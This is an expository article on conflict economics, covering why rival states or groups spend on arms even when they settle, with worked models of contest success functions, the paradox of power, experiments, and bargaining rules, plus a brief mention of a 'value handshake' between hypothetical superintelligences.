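# Why rational rivals arm even when they expect to settle

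## The cost of a peace kept by arms

Conflict economics is the study of how people, gangs and states divide their resources between producing things and taking or defending them. Economists in the field use "butter" for whatever a side values and can produce, and "guns" for anything it spends on the capacity to take or defend, from rifles to missile research. One of the field's main results is that two rivals may reach a settlement that both prefer to fighting, keep to it, and still end up poorer than they needed to be, because each spent resources on guns beforehand to get better terms.

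The result matters most under anarchy, which *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) defines as the absence of an authority capable of policing agreements. Political scientists use the term whether or not there is disorder. Two neighbouring states live in anarchy in this sense, and so do two drug gangs, since neither gang can take the other to court.

### Two puzzles

The better-known puzzle is why wars happen at all. Fearon explains it with an example in which two sides bargain over $100. They can agree on a split, or either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each side. Any split that gives each side at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting.

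The example generalises. Let side A win a war with probability p, and let the war cost A and B the fractions c_A and c_B of the prize. Both sides then prefer to war any split that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of that range is the total cost of the war, so a deal exists as long as war costs something. Fearon assumes only that there is some true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the prize finely enough.

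Fearon thinks two explanations for why rational sides fight hold up well. The first is that the sides may have private information about their strength or resolve, and a reason to lie about it. If each is certain that it would win, each holds out for at least $80, and no split of the $100 satisfies both. The second is that one side may expect the other to break the deal later, once it would gain by doing so. He finds a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, logically sound but less convincing, because states can usually add side payments. He also thinks that anarchy explains why nothing stops a state from using force, but not why a state would fight when it could settle and avoid the losses of war.

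The second puzzle is why the two sides pay for arms when they do not fight. In Fearon's example the odds of war are already even when the bargaining starts, and somebody may have paid to make them so. Suppose that before the talks each side can spend $10 on guns. If both do, or neither does, the odds stay even. If only one does, it would win three wars in four. What each side ends up with, after paying for its guns, looks like this:

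| | B buys no guns | B buys guns |
|---|---|---|
| A buys no guns | A $50, B $50 | A $25, B $65 |
| A buys guns | A $65, B $25 | A $40, B $40 |

In the lopsided cells, only one side has guns. Each side's disagreement point is its expected payoff from war, which is what it gets if the talks fail. If A alone has guns, that is $75 − $20 = $55 for A and $25 − $20 = $5 for B. War would leave the two sides with $60 in total, so a settlement saves $40. Under the split-the-surplus rule, each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half of the saving, or $20, which makes $75 for A and $25 for B. A has already spent $10 on guns, so it keeps $65.

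The mathematician John Nash proposed a more general rule, the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. When the sides are dividing money and each values every dollar alike, it gives the same split. Here each side gains $20, so the product is 400, and moving a dollar either way lowers the product to 399.

A does better with guns whether B has none ($65 against $50) or has them too ($40 against $25). B faces the same comparison, so both buy. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. The two sides then split the $100 evenly, as they would have done without guns, but together they have spent $20 on guns that they never fire.

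Economists call this kind of loss, which is nobody else's gain, a deadweight loss. Both sides would sign a treaty against guns, but under anarchy nobody would enforce it, and each would gain $15 by cheating. Guns move $25 of the prize in this example, so neither side would buy any if they cost more than that. In general, how much rivals arm depends on how strongly a lead in guns shifts the odds, and the formal models are largely about that relationship.

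An answer to the first puzzle need not help with the second. If the two sides in the example had no secrets and knew the exact odds, they would have no reason to fight, but every number in the table would stay the same. Fearon later took up the second puzzle in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), which models two states that choose how much to arm in each period. In that model, states use arms to deter attack and take territory, and arms also influence how the states resolve their disputes.

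### From Haavelmo to the present

Economists were slow to study conflict, although two founders of the discipline had written about it. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) quotes Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 divided self-interested action into "war" and "contract", and Vilfredo Pareto, who in 1906 distinguished producing goods from appropriating goods that others had produced. Economists then built their theory almost entirely on contract and production.

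According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, Trygve Haavelmo was the first economist to model the choice between producing and appropriating, in 1954. He thought it important for understanding economic development. They write that this model had no discernible impact, unlike his work in econometrics, which shaped that field. Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman led the revival decades later. In 1989, Hirshleifer gave the name "technologies of conflict" to the formulas that turn both sides' guns into each side's chance of winning. Most economists now call them contest success functions. Stergios Skaperdas and Michelle Garfinkel published models in 1992 and 1994. In 1993, "Guns, Butter, and Anarchy", an article by the political scientist Robert Powell, brought the same trade-off into the study of international relations.

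When Garfinkel and Skaperdas surveyed the field, they treated arming without overt conflict as an ordinary case, with guns serving as a bargaining tool and a deterrent. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (2025), two countries arm and then choose between war and a settlement. War can be destructive and rules out trade between them, but it also ends the need to pay for arms later, while under a settlement they must keep paying.

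Skaperdas and Vaidya define conflict as any interaction in which the parties choose costly inputs that work against one another, which includes lobbying and lawsuits as well as armed rivalry. When two lobbies compromise, the terms still depend on what each has spent on influence.

### How large the bill is

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or about $352 per person. That is 2.5 per cent of world output, the highest share since 2009. Spending has risen for eleven years in a row and by 41 per cent over the past decade. China spends an estimated 1.7 per cent of its output on its military, the United States 3.1 per cent and Ukraine 40 per cent.

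A few of these budgets closely resemble the example above. Algeria and Morocco are not at war with each other, but they have not settled their differences. Algeria spent 8.8 per cent of its output on its military in 2025, a quarter of all government spending. SIPRI attributes both countries' military budgets largely to the long-standing tension between them, especially over Western Sahara.

Only part of the 2.5 per cent, though, is spent on bargaining position. Russia and Ukraine, which are at war, together account for 9.5 per cent of the world total. Somalia arms against an insurgency at home. SIPRI's definition also includes peacekeeping, soldiers' pensions, aid to other countries' forces, and military research, some of which has civilian uses. Skaperdas and Vaidya note that the internet and computers have military roots, but ask why a government that wants such technologies would not fund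 civilian research directly. SIPRI does leave out veterans' benefits, which lowers the total. One tank may serve to fight, to deter and to improve the terms of a deal, and budgets do not show how much of its cost goes to each purpose.

Coe and Dalton's *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War* attempts to compare the cost of arming with the cost of war from 1960 to 2008. For arming, they add up military budgets, which they consider an underestimate because budgets leave out the civilian output that conscripts would have produced. The cost of war is much harder to estimate. For most wars, researchers have counted only battle deaths, and more than a third of the best estimates of those are missing, so Coe and Dalton fill the gaps statistically. They value each death at about 150 times the annual output per head of the dead person's country, a ratio that economists infer from the extra pay workers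 want for dangerous jobs and the extra money consumers pay for safer products.

Coe and Dalton then multiply the value of the battle deaths to cover everything else, such as injuries, famine, disease, wrecked buildings and disrupted trade. The multiplier comes from the few cases where someone has tried to estimate the full cost. The total was about 10 times the value of the battle deaths for Iraq in its war with Iran, and about 34 times for the United States in Iraq, leaving out military spending during the war. Coe and Dalton assume that the multiplier rises with a country's wealth, because rich countries fight with more equipment and fewer soldiers. For other wars, they either draw a straight line through the known cases or use a step. The step gives countries poorer than Iran and Iraq the Iraqi multiplier and all richer ones the American multiplier, which makes war look as expensive as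 their assumption allows.

They also have to decide whether a wartime army counts as a cost of arming or of war. The table gives the cost of arming divided by the cost of war. In the first row, all military spending counts as arming. In the other rows, if a state is in a war that Coe and Dalton class as existential, they count all its military spending as a cost of war. If the war is limited, they count only the stated share.

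| Military spending during wars | Multiplier from the straight line | Multiplier from the step |
|---|---|---|
| All counts as arming | 2.95–3.49 | 1.94–2.24 |
| 5% charged to war | 2.25–2.57 | 1.29–1.46 |
| 20% charged to war | 2.10–2.40 | 1.20–1.36 |
| 40% charged to war | 1.91–2.18 | 1.09–1.23 |

Arming costs more than war in every cell. But only the most favourable cell supports Coe and Dalton's headline claim that arming cost humanity "at least three times as much as war", and even that cell includes some values below three. A fairer summary would be that arming cost between 1.1 and 3.5 times as much as war.

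The evidence is also thin, as Coe and Dalton partly concede. They know of only four full accounts of what a war cost a belligerent, and their draft has worked out the multiplier for two of them. They call the link between wealth and the multiplier tight, but they cannot test it directly. They can test whether richer countries have more capital-heavy militaries, and output per head explains 23 per cent of that variation. One of their robustness checks also does not fit their own results. They report that under the step method both multipliers would have to be four times too low before war became costlier than arming. But doubling both multipliers doubles the estimated cost of every war, which should already be enough to offset a ratio of about two.

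The choice of years may matter more than any of this. A count that starts in 1960 leaves out both world wars and covers a period without a nuclear war. Someone who believes that arms prevented such a war will say that the spending kept the cost of war low. Coe and Dalton reply that when both sides arm, the balance between them need not change, but peace becomes more expensive and war relatively more attractive. Their reply depends on a theory of deterrence, and adding up past costs cannot show whether it is right.

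Skaperdas and Vaidya compare the costs of conflict with the inefficiencies caused by taxes and trade restrictions, which economics students spend far more time on. They report estimates of deadweight loss of 0.5 to 2.48 per cent of output from taxes and 0.01 to 0.2 per cent from trade restrictions. World military spending, at 2.3 per cent of output in the 2023 figures they use, is more than ten times the highest estimate for trade restrictions but slightly below the highest for taxes. SIPRI's figure for 2025 is about level with the highest tax estimate. Their stronger claim, that the costs of conflict far exceed these losses, depends on also counting the damage from wars and crime. For instance, they cite an estimate that conflict costs countries 8 per cent of consumption on average.

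The comparison also slightly overstates the cost of arming. The deadweight loss of a tax excludes the revenue, which can still be spent, whereas Skaperdas and Vaidya count the entire military budget as a cost. That is right only to the extent that each side's guns merely offset the other's. On the other hand, governments pay for guns with taxes, and Skaperdas and Vaidya put the current consensus for American income tax at roughly 20 cents of extra loss per dollar raised. The safest conclusion is probably that the losses from arming are in the same range as those from taxation, which economists have always considered large enough to study.

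### The value handshake

All of these rivals are human, and they remain rivals after they settle. Some writers on artificial intelligence have imagined a deal in which the rivals merge. *Values handshakes*, an entry on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, takes the idea from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. Two superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any human, meet in space. One wants to turn the universe into paperclips and the other into thumbtacks, and both know that the first has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. In a value handshake, they replace themselves with a single successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Alexander counts military buildup among the losses that such rivals could avoid. But he also sets the weights by strength or by the chance of victory, and in the $100 example both sides bought guns because the settlement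 followed the odds. The handshake clearly prevents the losses of battle. It is much less clear whether it also prevents the buildup, because each AI might arm before the meeting to get a larger weight in the merger.

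## How much rivals arm when the winner takes all

In the $100 example, each side bought either $10 of guns or none, and the effect on the odds was assumed. To work out how much rivals arm when they can choose any amount, economists need a contest success function, which gives side 1's probability p of winning a fight for any amounts of guns, G1 and G2, that the two sides buy. This probability rises with G1 and falls with G2, and side 2 wins with probability 1 − p.

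The simplest models assume that the winner takes everything, but p can also stand for a share of the prize, as Hirshleifer (1989) points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. A side that cares only about its average winnings is indifferent between a 40 per cent chance of the whole prize and a certain 40 per cent of it. The results below therefore also hold for rivals who never fight and divide the prize in proportion to their chances of winning. Negotiation can produce other divisions, which change the incentive to arm.

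### Turning guns into odds

Most of the literature uses the ratio form:

p = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m)

If neither side has guns, p is 1/2. Otherwise only the ratio of guns matters, so 20 guns against 10 give the same odds as 2,000 against 1,000. The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is. A side with twice as many guns as its rival wins 59 per cent of the time if m is 0.5, 67 per cent if m is 1 and 80 per cent if m is 2. In *Anarchy*, Skaperdas (2005) suggests that m was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for medieval feudal levies.

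The main alternative is the logistic form, in which only the difference in guns matters:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G2 − G1)))

In the logistic form, a lead of 10 guns gives the same chance of winning at 10 against 0 as at 1,010 against 1,000. The slope k sets how much a lead raises that chance. In the $100 example, a side with guns won three wars in four against a side with none, which fits the logistic form with k at about 0.11 per dollar. No version of the ratio form fits, because in that form a side with any guns is certain to beat a side with none.

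The two forms rest on different assumptions about luck. Suppose each side's performance in battle is its guns plus a random amount, and the better performance wins. With a suitable distribution for the random amount, this produces the logistic form. If luck multiplies a side's guns instead, the result is the ratio form, and a higher m means that luck matters less. Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit this second derivation to Hirshleifer and Riley for m = 1 and to Jia for other values. Multiplying by luck also explains why an armed side is certain to beat an unarmed one, since a side with no guns has a performance of zero however lucky it is.

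Both formulas treat the sides alike. Where one side has an advantage at equal guns, for example because it is defending, economists can add a contest bias ψ to the ratio form:

p = ψG1^m / (ψG1^m + (1 − ψ)G2^m)

With equal guns, side 1 now wins with probability ψ. If side 1 is an attacker with ψ = 1/3 and m = 1, it needs twice as many guns as the defender to have an even chance of winning.

Economists routinely estimate production functions from data, but Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no such estimates for contest success functions when they wrote their 2007 survey. They attribute the ratio form's popularity partly to its convenient algebra, and say the logistic form is less common because several standard models have no stable solution with it. Although these are reasons of convenience, the choice of form determines whether rivals must arm at all.

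### Arming for a fixed prize

Suppose two identical sides contest a prize worth 2R, so that an even split would give each of them R. A gun costs one unit, win or lose. Side 1's expected payoff is

p × 2R − G1

Side 1 should keep adding guns until the last one raises its expected winnings by exactly one unit, which is what the gun costs. In the ratio form, one more gun raises p by about m × p(1 − p)/G1. Since the sides are identical, they end up with the same number of guns G and even odds, so p(1 − p) is 1/4. Setting the gain from the last gun equal to its cost gives

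(m/4G) × 2R = 1, and therefore G = mR/2

Each side then expects R − mR/2.

If R = 100 and m = 1, the prize is 200 and each side builds 50 guns. Each side has an even chance of winning the 200, worth 100 on average, and spends 50 on guns, so it expects to net 50. If neither side armed, each would expect 100. Together, the two sides spend half the prize on guns without changing the odds.

Neither side can do better by changing only its own number of guns. Against a rival with 50 guns, a side that builds 40 expects 48.9, a side that builds 60 expects 49.1, and a side that builds none expects 0.

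The rivals waste a fraction m/2 of the prize on guns, where m measures how decisive an advantage in guns is. Doubling the prize doubles the guns, so this fraction stays the same. Garfinkel and Skaperdas keep m at or below 1, so at most half the prize is wasted. A higher m leaves both sides worse off, because each extra gun then raises a side's chance of winning by more, and both sides buy more guns.

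A bias in the contest, by contrast, reduces arming. With m = 1 and ψ = 0.8, the same calculation gives 32 guns on each side instead of 50. Guns shift the odds most when the fight would be close, so a lopsided contest gives both sides less reason to arm. The favoured side's expected payoff is 128 and the other side's is 8.

### Arming when guns use up butter

A fixed prize is a reasonable description of an oil field or a strip of land, but it leaves out the trade-off between guns and butter. In the guns-versus-butter model, which Hirshleifer developed in the late 1980s, each side has R units of resources that the other cannot seize. It can turn each unit into one gun or one unit of butter. The winner takes all the butter that both sides have produced, so side 1's expected payoff is

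p × (2R − G1 − G2)

One more gun again raises p. This time it costs side 1 a unit of butter, but side 1 would have enjoyed that butter only if it had won. The expected cost is therefore p instead of 1. With identical sides, p is 1/2, and the balance of gain and cost becomes

(m/4G) × 2(R − G) = 1/2, and therefore G = mR/(m + 1)

Each side expects R/(m + 1). With R = 100 and m = 1, each side again builds 50 guns and expects 50, against 100 without arms. At lower decisiveness the two models diverge. With R = 100, they give:

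| Decisiveness m | Guns per side, fixed prize | Expected payoff | Guns per side, guns versus butter | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12.5 | 87.5 | 20 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 75 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When m is below 1, rivals arm more heavily when they contest their own output than when they contest an oil field of the same value. A side that makes a gun gives up some butter, but its rival might have won that butter and so bears part of the loss, which encourages arming. Guns also leave less butter to win, which makes winning less valuable and discourages arming. At m = 1 the two effects cancel.

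### The paradox of power

In the guns-versus-butter model, a rich side and a poor one can build the same number of guns. Suppose that side 1 has 140 units of resources and side 2 has 60, with m = 1 and no difference in skill. Both build 50 guns, because the number depends only on their average resources, which are still 100. Side 1 puts 36 per cent of its resources into guns and side 2 puts in 83 per cent. They produce 90 and 10 units of butter, and each expects half of the total, or 50. Side 2 is only slightly worse off than if its property were secure, while side 1 has lost almost two thirds of what it could have produced.

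Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power in 1991. The poor side has much more to gain from a better chance at the rich side's butter than from producing more of its own, so it puts a larger share of its resources into fighting. The two sides end up equal in the strong form of the paradox, as in this example, while in the weak form the gap between them only narrows.

At m = 1, the poor side can match the rich side's guns only if it has more than a third of the rich side's resources. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (2008) note in *The Paradox of Power* that high decisiveness also undoes the paradox. With resources of 140 and 60, the poor side runs out once m passes 1.5. At m = 4, it puts all 60 units into guns and still loses most of the time, because the rich side puts about 75 into guns and uses the rest for butter. The rich side then gets 71 per cent of the butter, slightly more than its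 70 per cent share of the resources.

Differences in skill have a stranger effect. Give both sides 100 units of resources, with m = 1, but let side 1 make two units of butter from each unit of resources while side 2 makes one. Both still make one gun per unit. A gun now costs side 1 two units of butter and costs side 2 only one, so side 2 builds more of them. If β1 and β2 are the two productivities, dividing one side's balance of gain and cost by the other's gives

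G2/G1 = (β1/β2)^(1/(m + 1))

which is the square root of 2 here. The full outcome is:

| | Side 1 | Side 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Butter per unit of resources | 2 | 1 |
| Guns | 43.9 | 62.1 |
| Butter produced | 112.1 | 37.9 |
| Share of all butter | 41.4% | 58.6% |
| Butter expected | 62.1 | 87.9 |
| Butter if property were secure | 200 | 100 |

Side 1, the better producer, makes three quarters of the butter but can expect only about two fifths of it. If the two sides were equally productive, each would expect 50. Doubling side 1's productivity adds only 12 to its own expected butter and 38 to its rival's. In a model of innovation that Skaperdas cites, Gonzalez found conditions under which a better technology would lower the adopter's consumption, so a country would refuse it even if it were free.

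Skaperdas sees the pattern in the repeated conquest of settled, productive states by peoples from the Central Asian steppe. He mentions the medieval historian Ibn Khaldun, who thought such conquerors grow soft once they settle and then fall to the next wave. But these examples were chosen to fit the result, and Skaperdas warns against taking it literally. Productive countries are sometimes powerful too. In versions of the model where the sides dislike risk or produce different kinds of goods, more resources do bring more power. In more general models, a side's share still tends to fall when its own productivity in butter rises.

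This result depends mostly on the assumption that side 1 is better only at making butter. Suppose that side 1 could also make two guns from each unit of resources, as a country with better factories probably could. Each side would then give up one unit of butter for each gun, both would build 75 guns, and they would share the butter equally. Side 1 would no longer be the weaker party, but it would still get only half of the butter after producing most of it. For industrial states, this equal split seems a better guide than the 41.4 per cent.

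### What people do in the laboratory

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) reports 24 experiments that tested the model with 279 subjects. The subjects chose between producing income and fighting over it. Some kept the same partner throughout, and others got a random partner each round. The experimenters compared the subjects' choices with the Nash equilibrium and with the cooperative solution, which gives the pair the largest joint income.

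The Nash equilibrium did far better, and the results also supported the paradox of power. But subjects typically deviated somewhat towards cooperation, more so with fixed partners than with changing ones. They were also further from the Nash equilibrium in the sixteenth round than over the experiment as a whole, and partners tended to deviate in the same direction. Durham and colleagues think this is consistent with people learning to cooperate, which is easier when the same two people keep meeting.

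In the wider experimental literature on contests, people typically make the opposite error and spend far more than the equilibrium amount. Sheremeta (2013) surveyed contest experiments and found a median overbidding rate of 72 per cent. In the fixed-prize example, that would be 86 guns on each side instead of 50, and each side would expect 14 instead of 50. The explanations Sheremeta considers include mistakes, distorted perceptions of probability, concern about how the other side does, and the pleasure of winning.

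In one set of experiments people wasted a little less than the theory predicts, but in the larger literature they usually wasted much more. The difference may come from the guns-versus-butter design, where subjects can see that fighting destroys income they could have produced, or from the subjects meeting repeatedly. Neither source establishes the cause. Experimenters in such studies supply the contest success function themselves, so the results are evidence of how people respond to a given function, not of which function describes a real war.

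### Whether somebody must arm

That gap matters for the claim that, under anarchy, somebody must arm. In the ratio form, the claim is true for every value of m. If neither side has guns, each has an even chance of winning. If one side then builds any guns at all, even a thousandth of one, it wins for certain. With R = 100 in the guns-versus-butter model, a side that builds one gun gives up one unit of butter and raises its expected payoff from 100 to 199. Zero guns on both sides can therefore never be an equilibrium, however costly the fight or however much both sides would prefer peace.

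*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* says the ratio form has "a crucial flaw" because it allows neither mutual peace nor one side's submission to be an equilibrium, although both happen in the world. The form gives total victory to any side that arms at all against an unarmed rival, but in reality one rifle would not conquer an unarmed country of ten million people.

In the logistic form the first gun buys only a small improvement in the odds, and that may not be worth its cost. Take two equal sides in the guns-versus-butter model, both unarmed. There are 2R units of butter at stake. The first gun raises p by about k/4, so it adds

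(k/4) × 2R = kR/2

to the side's expected butter. It costs one unit of butter, which the side would have enjoyed with probability 1/2. The gun is not worth building if kR/2 is at most 1/2, which means

kR ≤ 1

Later guns are even less attractive. As a side's lead in guns grows, each additional gun raises its chance of winning by less, the pot is smaller, and the side is more likely to have won the butter it gives up to build the gun. If the first gun is not worth building, none is, and unarmed peace is an equilibrium.

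With R = 100, the threshold is k = 0.01. At that value, a side that builds 10 guns against an unarmed rival wins 52.5 per cent of the time, but the pot shrinks to 190, so it expects 99.7 instead of the 100 it would expect by staying unarmed. If k is 0.02, the same 10 guns give it a 55 per cent chance of winning and an expected 104.5, so the two sides will not both stay unarmed.

Above the threshold, each side builds R − 1/k guns and expects 1/k units of butter, an amount that doesn't depend on R. Once two equal rivals are rich enough to start arming, all further growth in their resources goes into guns. At k = 0.02, they build 50 guns each if R is 100 and 150 guns each if R is 200, and in both cases each side expects 50 units of butter. The condition for staying unarmed, kR ≤ 1, holds when the rivals are poor or their weapons are ineffective. Growth can therefore end an unarmed peace between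 equals without any change in weapons or intentions.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that, for a fixed prize, the logistic form has no equilibrium in which each side settles on a definite number of guns. This is true only when kR is greater than 2, because a side that falls slightly behind would then do better by leaping ahead or giving up. When kR is 2 or less, the first gun adds at most one unit to expected winnings and costs one unit, so both sides can stay unarmed here too.

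None of this depends on the particular shape of the logistic curve. Suppose that each side has some strength a before it buys any guns, because of its terrain, its numbers or a population that would be hard to subdue. Adding a to each side's guns in the ratio form, with m = 1, gives

p = (G1 + a) / (G1 + G2 + 2a)

In the guns-versus-butter model, equal sides now build (R − a)/2 guns each. With R = 100, that is 50 guns when a is zero, 40 when a is 20, and none when a is 100 or more. The conclusion that somebody must arm depends entirely on setting a to exactly zero, but the conclusion that rivals usually arm to some extent is more robust, since they do so here whenever a is smaller than R.

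### Peace with one side on top

If unarmed peace is possible, so is a peace in which only one side has guns. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, showed that two parties can avoid conflict even when they meet only once, and that they can cooperate while one dominates the other. He also found that, other things being equal, a party has less power the more its resources are worth in production.

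The logistic form shows when both sides will stay unarmed. When neither side has guns, the total butter is B0 = β1R1 + β2R2. A side's first gun raises its expected butter by (k/4) × B0 through better odds of winning, but lowers it by β/2 because the side produces β fewer units and had a 1/2 chance of keeping them. Both sides therefore stay unarmed if kB0/2 is no greater than β1 and no greater than β2. This condition is easier to meet when weapons have little effect on the odds and the sides are about equally productive. If one side is much less productive than the other, it gives up little butter per gun compared with the total at stake, so it will be the first to arm.

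Return to the sides that make two units and one unit of butter from each unit of resources, with 100 units of resources each. Three values of k give three kinds of outcome:

| Slope k | Guns, side 1 | Guns, side 2 | Share of side 1 | Butter expected, side 1 | Butter expected, side 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 150 | 150 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 44 | 39% | 100 | 156 |
| 0.02 | 38 | 73 | 33% | 50 | 100 |

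In the top row neither side arms, but side 1 still doesn't keep all the butter it produces. It produces 200 of the 300 units and gets 150, because in this model equal odds of winning mean equal shares.

In the middle row side 2 dominates, holding all the guns and taking 61 per cent of the butter. The two sides can avoid fighting by dividing the butter according to the odds. Side 1 could also arm but would be worse off, because it would give up two units of butter for each gun and improve its odds too little. Side 2 dominates in this way when k is between about 0.0067 and 0.0123. Above that range both sides arm, and total expected butter falls to half of what it was when neither armed.

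In the middle row, side 2's guns leave it 6 units better off than in the unarmed outcome and side 1 about 50 units worse off. Both sides would be better off if side 1 gave side 2 ten units to stay unarmed. But under anarchy, side 2 could take the ten units and build the guns anyway.

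## How arms set the terms of a settlement

Rivals who cannot hold each other to a number of guns may still strike a bargain over butter once the guns exist. Each can see what the other has built, work out what a fight would bring, and accept a share instead. Garfinkel and Skaperdas model this as a game with two stages:

1. Both sides choose their guns at the same time. Whatever resources they have left go into butter.
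2. They negotiate over the butter. If they agree on a split, each takes its share. If talks fail, they fight, and the winner takes whatever butter survives.

A settlement needs both sides to agree, but either can start a fight alone, so neither will accept less than its disagreement payoff, which is what it expects to get from fighting. Arms can also make the deal hold under anarchy, where no court can enforce it, because a side that took more than its share would set off the fight that the settlement avoided.

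Both sides know what settlement any pair of arsenals would produce, and they choose their arms accordingly. How much they arm therefore depends on the rule they expect to use to divide the goods they are bargaining over.

### Why armed rivals settle

By the time talks begin, each side has paid for its guns and cannot get the resources back, so it only has to compare the share on offer with what it expects from a fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give three reasons why both sides would usually prefer to settle.

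One reason to settle is that fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose each side has built 50 guns, they have 100 units of butter between them, and half of the butter would survive a fight (the surviving fraction φ is 0.5). With even odds, each side can expect 25 units from fighting, so both gain from any split that gives each more than 25.

Risk aversion has the same effect even if a fight destroys nothing. If a side values x units of butter at √x, each extra unit matters less to it than the one before. An even chance of 100 units or nothing then has an average value of 5, the same as a certain 25 units. The side will therefore accept any share above 25, although it would win 50 units on average by fighting.

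The last reason is that some goods are more useful in combination, which economists call complementarity. Suppose two sides contest 100 plots of land, each side has 25 workers, and output is the square root of the product of land and labour. The winner of a fight would produce 50 and the loser nothing, an average of 25. If they split the land evenly, each would produce about 35. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe a war that leaves the winner with more land than its people can work, while refugees crowd into what remains of the loser's territory.

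Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, thinks the damage a nuclear war would do has helped to prevent one. He also admits that such reasons to avoid war seem to predict too much peace. They should apply most strongly to countries with rich, complex economies, yet such countries fought two world wars.

None of the three reasons does anything about the guns, which both sides built before they had anything to settle.

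### Dividing by the odds

The simplest rule for a settlement gives each side a share of the disputed prize equal to its chance of winning a fight. Under this rule, rivals arm exactly as much as they would if they expected to fight.

Without destruction, the guns-versus-butter model balances the gain from the last gun against its cost in butter:

(m/4G) × 2(R − G) = 1/2

If the sides expect a destructive fight, only a fraction φ of the butter will survive, so the last gun wins less. But the unit of butter it used up would also have survived only with that same fraction. Both sides of the equation shrink by φ, and the solution stays the same:

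G = mR/(m + 1)

If the sides expect to divide all of the butter according to their odds of winning a fight, φ does not appear in the equation, and they build as many guns as they would if they expected to fight. Each then gets R/(m + 1), compared with φR/(m + 1) from a fight.

With R = 100, m = 1 and φ = 0.5, each side builds 50 guns whether it expects war or peace. Peace saves the 50 units of butter that a fight would have destroyed, but none of the 100 units of resources the two sides put into guns.

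### Splitting the surplus

If B is the total butter, a fight would give side 1 an expected pφB. Settling saves (1 − φ)B, and under the split-the-surplus rule side 1 gets half of that as well. Its share of the butter is therefore

φp + (1 − φ)/2

This rule is a weighted average of two others, dividing the butter according to each side's odds of winning a war and dividing it equally. The more destructive war would be, the more weight the equal split gets, from no weight if war would destroy nothing to full weight if it would destroy everything.

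An extra gun raises p as before, but the share rises by only φ times as much. The balance of gain and cost becomes

φ × (m/4G) × 2(R − G) = 1/2, and therefore G = φmR/(φm + 1)

The cost on the right no longer shrinks with φ, because nobody destroys any butter in a settlement. Each side ends up with R/(φm + 1). For R = 100 and m = 1:

| Surviving fraction φ | Guns per side | Payoff from the settlement | Expected payoff if both had armed for a fight |
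|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 5 |

The more destructive a war would be, the better both sides do in a settlement, because there is less to win by fighting and so less reason to arm. If one side in the bottom row doubled its guns to 18.2, it would win a fight two times in three. But only a tenth of the butter would survive the fight, so its share of the settlement would rise from 50 per cent to only 51.7 per cent. The extra guns would also reduce the total butter to be divided, so that side's payoff would fall from 90.9 to 89.2.

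Even at φ = 0.1, the two sides do not disarm completely. This again results from the ratio form, in which the first gun against an unarmed rival would raise a side's share from 50 to 55 per cent. In the logistic form, two equal sides stay unarmed if φkR is at most 1, which is easier to satisfy when war would destroy more. For example, rivals with R = 100 and k = 0.02 would build 50 guns each if war destroyed nothing, and none if it destroyed half the butter.

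### Who bears the damage

A costly war does not necessarily discourage arming. In the model, war destroys part of the prize, so the winner loses more than the loser does, but many of the costs of war do not fall more heavily on the winner.

In the $100 example, war cost each side $20 whoever won. The split-the-surplus rule gave A, which would win three wars in four, $75, the same as dividing the money by the odds of winning. If war cost each side $40 instead, A's disagreement payoff would be $35 and B's would be −$15. A settlement would save $80, and splitting that equally would again give A $75 and B $25. When war costs both sides the same amount, the size of that cost doesn't change the settlement, so arms are worth as much as before.

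Skaperdas also considers a war in which the loser bears an extra cost on top of losing the prize, which makes guns even more valuable. Suppose the prize is a fixed 200, m is 1, and the extra cost is 40. Under the split-the-surplus rule, each side would build 60 guns instead of 50, because guns now also improve its chance of avoiding the extra cost. A war of conquest that ruined the defeated country would be closer to this case than to the bottom row of the table.

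The prospect of a terrible war reduces arming, then, only to the extent that it spoils what the winner would get.

### When guns also cause the damage

If φ is constant, a war with 10 guns destroys the same fraction of the butter as a war with 100. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues object that this makes a fistfight as destructive as a battle with tanks and missiles. They cite Chang and Luo's 2013 model, in which heavier arms make war more destructive, as the notable exception. Economists call such destruction endogenous because it depends on choices made within the model.

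Endogenous destruction, which rises with the number of guns, can change which prospect leads to more guns. In the table below, R is 100 and m is 1. The middle column assumes that half the butter survives any fight. The last column assumes that each gun on either side destroys 0.5 per cent of the butter, so 50 guns on each side would also leave half.

| What both sides expect | Guns per side, fixed damage | Guns per side, damage rises with guns |
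|---|---|---|
| A fight | 50 | 33.3 |
| Settlement by the odds | 50 | 50 |
| Settlement by splitting the surplus | 33.3 | 38.2 |

If the damage from fighting is fixed, rivals never arm more when they expect to settle than when they expect to fight. If damage rises with the number of guns, they arm more when they expect to settle, under either rule. Each side then has a reason to build fewer guns if it expects to fight, since every gun will destroy some of the butter it hopes to win. That reason disappears if it expects to settle, because nobody will fire the guns.

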